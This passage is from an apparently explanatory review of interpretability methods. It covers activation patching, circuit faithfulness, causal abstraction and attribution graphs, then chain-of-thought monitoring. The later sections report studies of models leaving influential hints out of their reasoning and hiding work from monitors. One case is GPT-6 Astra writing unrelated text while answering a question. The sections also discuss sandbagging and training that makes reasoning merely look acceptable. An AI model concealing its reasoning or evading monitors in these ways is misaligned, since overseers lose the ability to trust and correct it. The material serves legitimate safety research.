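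The clock-time task in Qwen looked promising. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's activation from a prompt about adding time into one about subtracting it. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely.

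The head apparently carried general information about the source prompt, not the operation. When the two prompts required the same operation, moving the activation raised the source prompt's answer by 1.338. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. Without this control, the earlier result would look like evidence that the head carries the instruction to add.

Other heads that passed the repair test had almost no transfer effect, or moved the answer the wrong way:

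| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in log-probability of the source answer after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and task and found no clean transfer. Some of these failures are unsurprising because probes were sometimes much worse at identifying the specific operation than the type of task. They identified the type of task with 76–93% accuracy, but for Mistral's leading comparison head, they identified the operation with only 4% accuracy.

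A null result is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. Quirke therefore added a function vector to Qwen's activations on prompts that did not fully specify the task, which raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the vector never worked when the prompt explicitly required the opposite task, which is the situation the head experiments tested. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the prompt's instruction, raising success from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best random control. This worked in the one training run out of three that had formed a strong, compact representation of the operation.

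Quirke also tried to switch the inner operation in problems such as (a + b) × c. A direction in Qwen clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but adding it never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. On these problems, steering one of the two ways barely affected the output, so that half of the result is weaker. A second form, (a ± b) + c, also gave 0 out of 32.

The failed transfers count against the claim that the tested heads specify whether to add or subtract. The models could still have a transferable representation of the operation in the perceptrons, in the residual stream or across several heads. They could also still rely on the tested heads for other information that clock arithmetic needs. The ablations are the evidence that they do rely on these heads, although setting heads to zero can exaggerate how much.

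### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Researchers often choose a sparse autoencoder feature for steering by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this is a poor guide to what the feature does to the output. They first used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens most closely associated with each feature. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much forcing the feature on makes a listed token more likely after a neutral phrase:

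output score = P(feature forced on) − P(normal run)

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

Rank and probability here refer to the highest-ranked token on the list. In two Gemma 2 models, features in early layers tended to have high input scores, features in late layers tended to have high output scores, and few features scored highly on both.

One early feature responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature with a low output score can therefore still affect the output. This one acted as information about the preceding word rather than as an instruction to write "primary". By contrast, a later feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced fluent text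 about hair.

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores makes steering two to three times as effective. Part of that gain comes from comparing their results with another team's lower baseline. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. The earlier benchmark reported about 1.07 for prompting. The output score is useful for choosing features to steer with, but it sets features to ten times the strongest activation in the prompt, so it can't show how much the model relies on a feature at its natural strength.

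### Controls for testing natural use

If a direction seems to carry information, the simplest check is to copy the whole component between the same two prompts. This removed the effect in both the two-number example and GPT-2's perceptron. A second check is to keep later parts of the model within the range of values they naturally take. In the two-number example, the second number is naturally always 0, and holding it there also removes the effect. Path patching, which lets a change reach only one chosen later component, can then test whether the effect travels along the proposed route.

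Directions found by a search need extra checks because the search can select any direction that changes the output, whether or not the model was already using it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything written at a token's position passes through it, and checking more than the final output. The direction should also work on prompts that the search did not use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states. To support a claim about a particular computation, the effect should also be larger than that of moving an activation between prompts that share the computation or the answer.

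Patching natural values in both directions correctly sorts the network's four signals, including E, which had passed both the probe and the steering test. Copying one signal at a time from a run with the cue into a run without it raises the output only for A and B. E's natural value is never above 1, so copying it adds nothing. Copying A and B together from the run without the cue into the run with it removes the output, which confirms that the network relies on the pair. D has no effect in either direction, but only because none of these prompts activates it.

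## How can a proposed circuit be checked against the computation the model performs?

A patch or an ablation usually tests one component or direction, while a proposed circuit is a claim that a particular set of components and connections together causes a behaviour. Researchers usually test this claim by running the circuit without the rest of the model and comparing its outputs with the full model's. But a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs through a computation that the model doesn't perform, just as one person may answer 6 × 7 by adding up sevens and another may give the same answer from memory.

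### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues used three criteria to judge their circuit for GPT-2's name task. F(M) is the whole model's score on the task, and F(C) is the score when only the circuit C runs normally and uninformative values replace everything else. The sign ∖ means "without".

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

completeness gap = |F(M ∖ K) − F(C ∖ K)|

importance of part v = |F(C ∖ K) − F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v}))|

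K is any set of parts from the circuit. The circuit is faithful if the first gap is small, complete if the second is small for every K, and minimal if every part v is important for at least one K. Completeness therefore tests whether the circuit and the model break in the same way. (Canby and colleagues' "completeness", how fully an edit changes a property, is a different measure.)

The four-signal network shows why one criterion is not enough. Its output is min(1, A + B + D), where A, B and C copy the cue and D is normally 0. Let F be the output when the cue is present and 0 replaces any missing signal.

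| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | No, C is never important |

A circuit that includes signal A but omits its backup B looks perfectly faithful, because A alone reproduces the output. But if A is removed, the circuit outputs 0, while the whole network still outputs 1 because of B. A GPT-2 circuit that included the name mover heads but not their backups would have a similar fault. D is dormant, so it doesn't affect any of these scores.

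Testing completeness in full is rarely practical. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, which form about 67 million possible sets K. Papers often rely mainly on faithfulness instead, expressed as a fraction. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind models' sense of what is alive, uses

faithfulness = (m(patched) − m(corrupt)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupt))

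Here m is a logit difference. The patched run uses the corrupted prompt, with the circuit's connections carrying their values from the clean prompt. A score of 0 means the circuit restores none of the difference in m between the two prompts, and 1 means it restores all of it. The study picks the smallest circuit that scores at least 0.85. This rule tends to leave out backups, which add little to the score once the main part is in the circuit.

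Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2's logit difference when they replaced the other heads with average values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) scored the same circuit in other ways. Using values from other prompts gave lower scores than using averages, and averaging over more prompts raised the score. Ablating individual connections at specific word positions, which the paper describes as closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that on most prompts the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the whole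 model did.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this matters when researchers choose between circuits. They used four search methods. ACDC tests connections one at a time and drops those with little effect. EAP estimates the effects of all connections at once by multiplying the change in each connection's activation between two prompts by the gradient of the score. EAP-IG is a more accurate version of EAP. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. The table gives the average share of new prompts on which each method's circuits gave the same answer as the model, except for the year task, where it gives the share of valid answers. Within each task, all the circuits are the same size.

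| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Choosing a later year | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Completing Python documentation | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

No method was best in every test. EAP-IG did best on InterpBench, a set of small networks with known circuits, averaging at least 99.7% on each of the ten networks tested, while EAP averaged only 26% on one of them. On the Python task, even the circuit researchers worked out by hand gave the same answer as the model only about a third of the time.

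Geng and colleagues then took pairs of circuits from the same method and checked whether the one with higher faithfulness also gave more right answers on new prompts. On the four language-model tasks, it gave fewer right answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. For both measurements, the researchers replaced the rest of the model with values from other prompts. When they computed faithfulness with zeros instead, the share rose to between 37.6% and 44.1%.

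In the first comparison, the wrongly chosen circuit scored one or two percentage points lower on average, which is one or two of the 100 test prompts, so some of these reversals may be noise. The errors from using zeros were much larger among circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing the published one for the year task. Using zeros favored the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs, and that circuit scored 25.5 points lower on average. However, the test of which circuit was better also used values from other prompts. The result therefore shows that two kinds of ablation can rank circuits very differently, but not which ranking is closer to the intact model.

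Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to changes in the signals outside the circuits, which give the circuits' parts inputs they would never get in a normal run. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the outside signals to their normal values. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used to find it and on new ones. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the circuits in a pair were often close, so a few corrections could be luck. But in 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the outside signals was enough to correct the ranking. A part that does none of the task's work may still need to run normally for the circuit to function.

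### Testing what the parts compute

Causal abstraction tests both which parts of a network matter and what they compute, while circuit scores show only which parts matter. Researchers write down an algorithm, match each of its variables to part of the network, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or both don't. One algorithm for this has two intermediate variables:

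P = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

Q = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if P = Q, otherwise 0

In a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two neurons together encode P. One computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 when the objects match, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so neither neuron alone is enough to determine whether the objects match.

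We can test the match with a base input (5, 5, 3, 3), for which P and Q are both 1 and the answer is 1, and a source input (5, 2, 3, 3), for which P is 0. Giving the base run the source's value of P changes the algorithm's answer to 0. If the two neurons hold P, copying their activations from the source run into the base run should change the network's answer to 0 as well. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, over many pairs of inputs, for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

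A variable in a trained network seldom has its own neurons, so researchers apply a reversible map to a layer's activations, swap some of the resulting numbers and map back. DAS, the search method from the previous section, learns a rotation to use as this map. Earlier work had failed to match the variables directly to sets of neurons in a network trained on the matching task, but applying a rotation first made the match possible.

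Causal scrubbing instead makes swaps that should change nothing if the hypothesis is correct. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some inputs are equivalent for a given part of the network. Researchers replace that part's activation with its value on an equivalent input, do the same throughout the network, and check whether the behaviour survives. In the four-signal network, suppose the hypothesis is that only A and B carry the cue to the output. Researchers can then replace C with its value on any input, and A and B with their values on any input with the same cue. The output stays the same, so the hypothesis passes. The hypothesis that C matters too would also pass, because it allows fewer swaps. Scrubbing can therefore show that a hypothesis leaves out something important, but it doesn't detect unnecessary parts.

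### Thousands of explanations for one small network

These tests would settle how a network works if only one explanation could pass them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether more than one could, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

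Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations, and found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from algorithms and looked for matches in the network. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 places altogether.

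As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings explaining a network rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Some of this ambiguity comes from a lenient test, which counted a circuit as perfect if it gave the right outputs alone. By that standard, A and B are two separate perfect circuits in the four-signal network. A completeness test would reject each one alone and accept the circuit containing both. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they passed a test of internal states. But XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added to them, so few different swaps could have distinguished the explanations. Language models allow far more swaps, but they also have far more places to look for matches. Méloux and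 colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Joshi and colleagues call such a set of explanations an equivalence class, meaning that the available evidence cannot distinguish its members. This ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network's answers, but it matters a great deal when choosing which part to monitor, because two explanations that fit equally well can involve different neurons.

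### A map that can fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a further weakness in the map between activations and variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The proof makes four other assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
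- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Some activation at each layer leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The second assumption matters most. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible map can do the algorithm's computation itself, much as a probe can memorise its labels. The map can in effect look up the input, work out the value the algorithm's variable would have, and arrange the activations so that every swap leads to the output the algorithm requires.

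Sutter and colleagues tested how easily a map can learn this, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on a version of the name task. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet a nonlinear map gave perfect interchange accuracy for untrained models of every size. The problem therefore extends beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

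On the matching task, none of the maps the researchers tried fit an algorithm that starts by copying the whole first object. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance. They attribute this to the maps being too small. The "any algorithm" claim is therefore about what is possible in principle, and finding the map can be hard.

### Restricting the map and changing the inputs

Allowing only simple maps, such as rotations, is the obvious remedy, but it requires an assumption about how the network stores information. If that assumption is wrong, the test will miss variables that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues conclude that nobody has a principled way to choose how flexible the maps should be.

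Linear maps can also make a model appear to rely on a variable it doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. The neuron records whether the subject is a man or a woman, and the rest of the model doesn't use it. A linear map can link this neuron to the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Swapping the linked value between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as though the model based its verbs on gender. This resembles the dormant pathways in the previous section, but here the model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, and only the connection to gender comes from the map.

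They then found what looks like a real case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Other researchers had suggested that models use a "carry the one" variable. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions produced the expected changes with high accuracy. However, when the researchers deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.12% after deleting two random ones. The map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a true carry would never do.

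The researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the deletion, and Llama may well keep a carry variable somewhere else. Still, the two tests are worth running together, because interchange accuracy alone would have led us to identify these two dimensions as the carry, and a simple ablation cast doubt on that.

Geiger and colleagues respond differently to the theorem. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can fit to it, because the map does give control over the network's answers. But they deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. A good explanation predicts what the network will do on untried inputs. For example, if a child matches pairs of faces by checking whether the two faces in each pair are the same, the child should also be able to match pairs of arrows, provided they can tell up from down. An algorithm that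 fits only because of an elaborate map gives no reason to expect this kind of generalization.

This makes the dispute testable, as long as the new inputs differ enough from the old ones. In the main Pythia experiments, the nonlinear maps worked on new sentences even in random models. They failed when Sutter and colleagues trained them on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set. Holding out a random sample of prompts would therefore not have exposed the problem.

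Circuits need the same check, though failures can be hard to interpret. In one set of results from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), EAP found a GPT-2 circuit for the name task using sentences with two people. The circuit's faithfulness was −0.62 on sentences with three people, but it was only 0.07 on the two-person sentences. EAP had therefore probably not found a working circuit to begin with, so the failure on three-person sentences is little evidence that GPT-2 handles the two kinds of sentence differently.

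Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose mechanism they already know, as Geng and colleagues did with InterpBench. Even there, an edited circuit sometimes scored higher than the true one while reproducing less of the network's behaviour. These networks may be easier to work with than real models. When values from other prompts were used, the worse of two discovered circuits had the better faithfulness score in 8.7% of InterpBench pairs, compared with 18.0% for the language models, though the tasks also differed. A method that fails on a known network is unlikely to be reliable on a large model, but success on a known network is weaker evidence that the method will be reliable on a large one.

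### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Conventional circuits are made of whole attention heads and perceptrons, and researchers learn little about what a perceptron does from finding that it matters. Attribution graphs have smaller parts. To build one, researchers first make a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the perceptrons. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a perceptron's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers.

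Circuit Tracer, a 2025 tool that Barez and colleagues describe, uses these features to draw a graph for a single prompt. The nodes are mainly the active features, and the connection from feature s to feature t has the weight

weight = z × (sum over layers of r · J w)

Here z is the activation of s, and w is the direction that s writes at a given layer. The matrix J describes how the attention heads and the residual stream carry that contribution to t, and r is the direction that t reads. If s has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the input of t, the weight is 1. Circuit Tracer holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt so that the weights include only direct effects. The graph can therefore show what information moved between words, but not why the heads attended to those words.

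Researchers often judge a replacement by how much of the model's performance it preserves:

loss recovery = (L(replacement) − L(ablated)) / (L(original) − L(ablated))

L is the loss, or error in predicting text, and "ablated" means that zeros, averages or noise take the place of the activations. If the original has a loss of 3, the replacement 3.5 and the ablated model 8, the replacement recovers 90% of the loss that ablation adds. But this score compares only outputs, so a replacement can score well using a mechanism the original doesn't have.

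For example, suppose a perceptron passes on two signals separately:

y₁ = max(0, x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₂)

In the training text, x₁ and x₂ are always both 0 or both 1. Training penalises a transcoder for each active feature, so it has a reason to replace the two neurons with a single feature,

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and to use f for both outputs. The replacement is exactly right on all the training text, and its loss recovery is 100%. Its graph shows one feature that needs both signals, although the original handles each signal separately. Setting x₁ to 0 while x₂ stays at 1 reveals the difference. The original outputs (0, 1) and the replacement outputs (0, 0).

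So researchers have to test the graph on the original model. They weaken or strengthen a feature's direction, let the rest of the model run, and check whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the example, the graph predicts that turning down x₁ will eliminate both outputs, but in the original model it eliminates only one.

A prediction can fail even if the transcoder learned the right mechanism, because the graph assumes that attention patterns stay fixed, while in the original model they can change. A successful prediction has the usual limits of steering and supports only the connections that the researchers tested. Even if all of those connections are correct, the graph can omit a backup mechanism, because transcoders reproduce the perceptrons imperfectly and researchers prune the graphs to make them readable.

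## Does a model rely on the reasoning it writes?

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read this text without a probe or a transcoder, so AI developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. But the answer may not depend on the text, just as a model may not rely on a direction that can be read from its activations.

Written reasoning can matter because a transformer produces each token in one forward pass through its layers, which has room for only a limited number of sequential steps. Each written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can work out an intermediate result, write it down and build on it. The reasoning is necessary if the model can't reach the answer without it, and decorative if it only justifies an answer the model reached in another way. A model can also rely on reasoning it doesn't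 need, by working out in writing an answer it could have reached in a single pass. Similarly, GPT-2 relies on its name movers although backups can largely replace them.

### Changing the text

The standard tests, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023), alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its answer changes. For example, if a model works out 17 × 24 by writing "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", a test could alter one of these steps and check whether the model still answers 408.

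| Test | Example | If the answer changes | If the answer is still 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | Stop after 340 and ask for the answer | The model needed the missing steps | The model can finish the sum internally, but may not have done so originally |
| Insert an error | Change 68 to 58 and let the model continue | An answer of 398 shows that the model used the written number | The model ignored the text, or noticed the error |
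| Use filler | Replace the steps with dots | The content of the steps mattered | The model needed extra passes at most |
| Paraphrase | Reword each step | The exact wording may have mattered | The ordinary meaning was enough, or the model didn't use the text |

Cutting the text is a kind of ablation, so it can disrupt the model or lead it to compensate internally. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) overlooks this compensation. It counts all the reasoning after a given step as unfaithful if replacing that reasoning with filler doesn't change the answer. But the replaced steps may have produced the answer in the original run, or checked it and found no error.

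Lanham and colleagues used paraphrasing to test whether a model relies on information hidden in the wording of its reasoning. They reworded the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue. On most tasks, the more they reworded, the more often the model returned to its original answer. If the answer had depended on a hidden message, it should have changed more often, because rewording more of the text would have destroyed more of the message. The paraphrases apparently kept whatever the model was using.

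### Planting hints

In another kind of experiment, researchers change the question rather than the reasoning. They add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B, they check whether it mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) reported such tests and found that models often left out hints that had influenced them.

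*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer models and collected 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, the model mentioned the hint neither in its reasoning nor in the answer it showed the user. Much more often, the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning, as it did in 62.7% of the cases where the hint involved something unethical. These rates depend on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), models acknowledged hints 69.7% of the time when one language model scored them, and 82.6% of the time under a method based partly on keywords.

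Hint experiments measure whether a model's written reasoning is complete, at least about the hint, but not whether the model relies on that reasoning. For example, a model might narrow four options to two in writing, then use the hint to choose between them without mentioning it. The reasoning would be incomplete, but without it the model might have chosen a different answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests the effect of inserting passages into a model's reasoning. One passage gives a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein, for example that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. Such passages changed the outputs, and the models did not disclose it. So reasoning text can affect an answer even when the model's later account omits it. But the researchers wrote these passages, so the experiment, like steering, doesn't show how often the model's own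 text controls the answer.

### When the model needs its reasoning

To explain the missing hints, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that earlier failures involved questions models could answer without reasoning, so the text could be a justification written after the fact. They argued that when a task is hard enough that the model needs the text, a monitor should be able to follow what the model is doing. In their experiments on such tasks, monitoring worked perfectly or nearly so. If they are right, a monitor should catch a harmful plan that takes a lot of working out, but it could miss a simple harmful act.

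Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, object that a model can need its reasoning for the answer without needing it for everything that affects the answer. In a medical diagnosis, it might need to convert laboratory values in writing, yet take the patient's age into account in a single pass. They distinguish four levels:

- **Level 0:** the model may not need the text at all.
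- **Level 1:** the model needs the text to reach the answer.
- **Level 2:** the model also needs it to process the particular influence that the monitor is looking for.
- **Level 3:** the model has to spend some minimum number of consecutive passes mainly on that influence.

To test the middle levels, Bürger and colleagues gave models patient records and removed one fact at a time. Let p₁ be the rate of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, both with written reasoning. Then

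R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the fact can have influenced. The true share may be higher, because the fact may also have affected answers that the model would have got right anyway. If p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%, R is 0.2. If only 5% of the correct answers come with reasoning that uses the fact, the monitorability score is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, where 1 is the maximum. Merely restating the fact doesn't count, since models often copy out the whole record before they start. The text counts as necessary if the model gives the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it has to answer immediately.

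When Qwen3-8B chose among ten possible thyroid diagnoses, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed reasoning, and a field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never presented either as a factor, so both factors scored close to zero.

Bürger and colleagues then checked whether these influences bypassed the reasoning. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and added the fact to the prompt. They kept the reasoning and its activations fixed and asked for the answer again. Adding the fact this way produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. So most of the influence came through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the fact. The influence may have come through the words, perhaps by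 slightly changing many small judgements, or through the activations behind them. The experiment can't separate the two because it held both fixed.

This is good evidence that necessary reasoning can be incomplete. However, it comes from harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, and the scores rest on the assumption that the reasoning should mention every fact with a sizeable effect. Larger models also leave things out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes health questions where a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of that influence.

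Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the model has to spend enough passes on the influence. Another OpenAI test supports this. Astra had to secretly solve a maths problem while doing a programming task and hide the answer in its code. Each problem needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some, but a monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time.

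### What can models do without writing anything?

Developers also measure how much a model can do when it has to answer immediately. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe the no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. They found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year. The underlying study, *Think Fast* by Gould, Ward and colleagues, used more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks.

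Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) applies several of these tests to Claude Mythos Preview. The model's time horizon on maths was much longer with reasoning than without, though the update gives neither figure. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt the model's maths, so the original wording probably held no hidden information that the model needed. Filler such as "1 2 3" helped somewhat. Anthropic thinks the model uses the extra forward passes for parallel computations, because filler can't carry a result from one step to the next.

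Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning gives a complete picture. But if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the text, Anthropic expects that the model isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it beyond what fits in one forward pass. This is less reassuring the more reasoning a model can do in one pass, and later measurements suggest that the amount has grown quickly.

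According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute put GPT-6 Astra's horizon on maths problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 of the *Think Fast* benchmarks and estimated that Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. This estimate depends on a strong assumption. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate its limit, and a direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes.

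The scores on individual benchmarks don't need this assumption. They give the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly without written reasoning:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

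Filler also helped Astra on competition maths, where adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its score by about 12 points. But adding the numbers from 1 to 10 lowered its score on numerical questions about strategic scheming by about 14 points.

A long horizon doesn't show that a model doesn't rely on the reasoning it writes. Astra can solve many of these maths problems in one pass, but may still work through them in its text when allowed to. Failure without the text is more informative, because it shows that the model needs the text for that task, provided the tester has found a good way to ask for an immediate answer.

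### Why hard tasks are a poor guide to easy ones

Models need written reasoning when a task takes more steps than fit in one pass. An easier task may fit, and then the model doesn't have to use what it writes. For example, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to think about the question in its reasoning. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. It did not use that text to reach the answer, but the same model could not hide its work on the hard maths problems.

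A hard task can also contain easy decisions. A programming job may take thousands of tokens of reasoning, but the decision to cheat on one test might take a single forward pass. Anthropic acknowledges that subtle sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may not require much step-by-step reasoning. So showing that a model needs written reasoning to write a program doesn't show that it needs that reasoning to decide whether to cheat.

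The boundary between easy and hard also moves with each model. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, gave a median forecast that horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028. Astra had probably passed that by September 2026. It also wrote shorter reasoning than its predecessor and more often wrote almost none, which OpenAI believes caused most of the decline in how well monitors could follow it. On several tests, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length.

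### How training can weaken the link

If training rewards reasoning for how it looks, a model can earn more reward by changing the text without changing what it does. The computation behind a bad action might continue in the activations while the text becomes more acceptable. Anthropic tries to avoid this by not training against monitors that read the reasoning. But a technical error let the code that assigned rewards see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. The effects of rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning can also pass from one model to the next through training data. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which descend from models that had some incentive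 to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Architectural changes could weaken the link without any such pressure, by letting a model take more steps before it has to write anything down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much unwritten step-by-step computation a design allows, so that companies can report it.

OpenAI's results suggest that ordinary training can have a similar effect. OpenAI measured how often models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words or alternate capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that the training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning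 text.

OpenAI found that this control rose together with the ability to answer without reasoning. This may be because a model that can do more in a single pass needs less of its text for the task and can write other things there. If so, control should be weakest on problems that the model can't solve without reasoning. The AI Security Institute found that Astra's control weakened over longer stretches, which fits this explanation, but longer text also gives a model more chances to slip.

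## How can testers find a capability that a model has but does not show?

A low test score can mean that a model lacks a skill, or that it has the skill but doesn't show it. The difference matters most for dangerous skills, because a misleadingly low score could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

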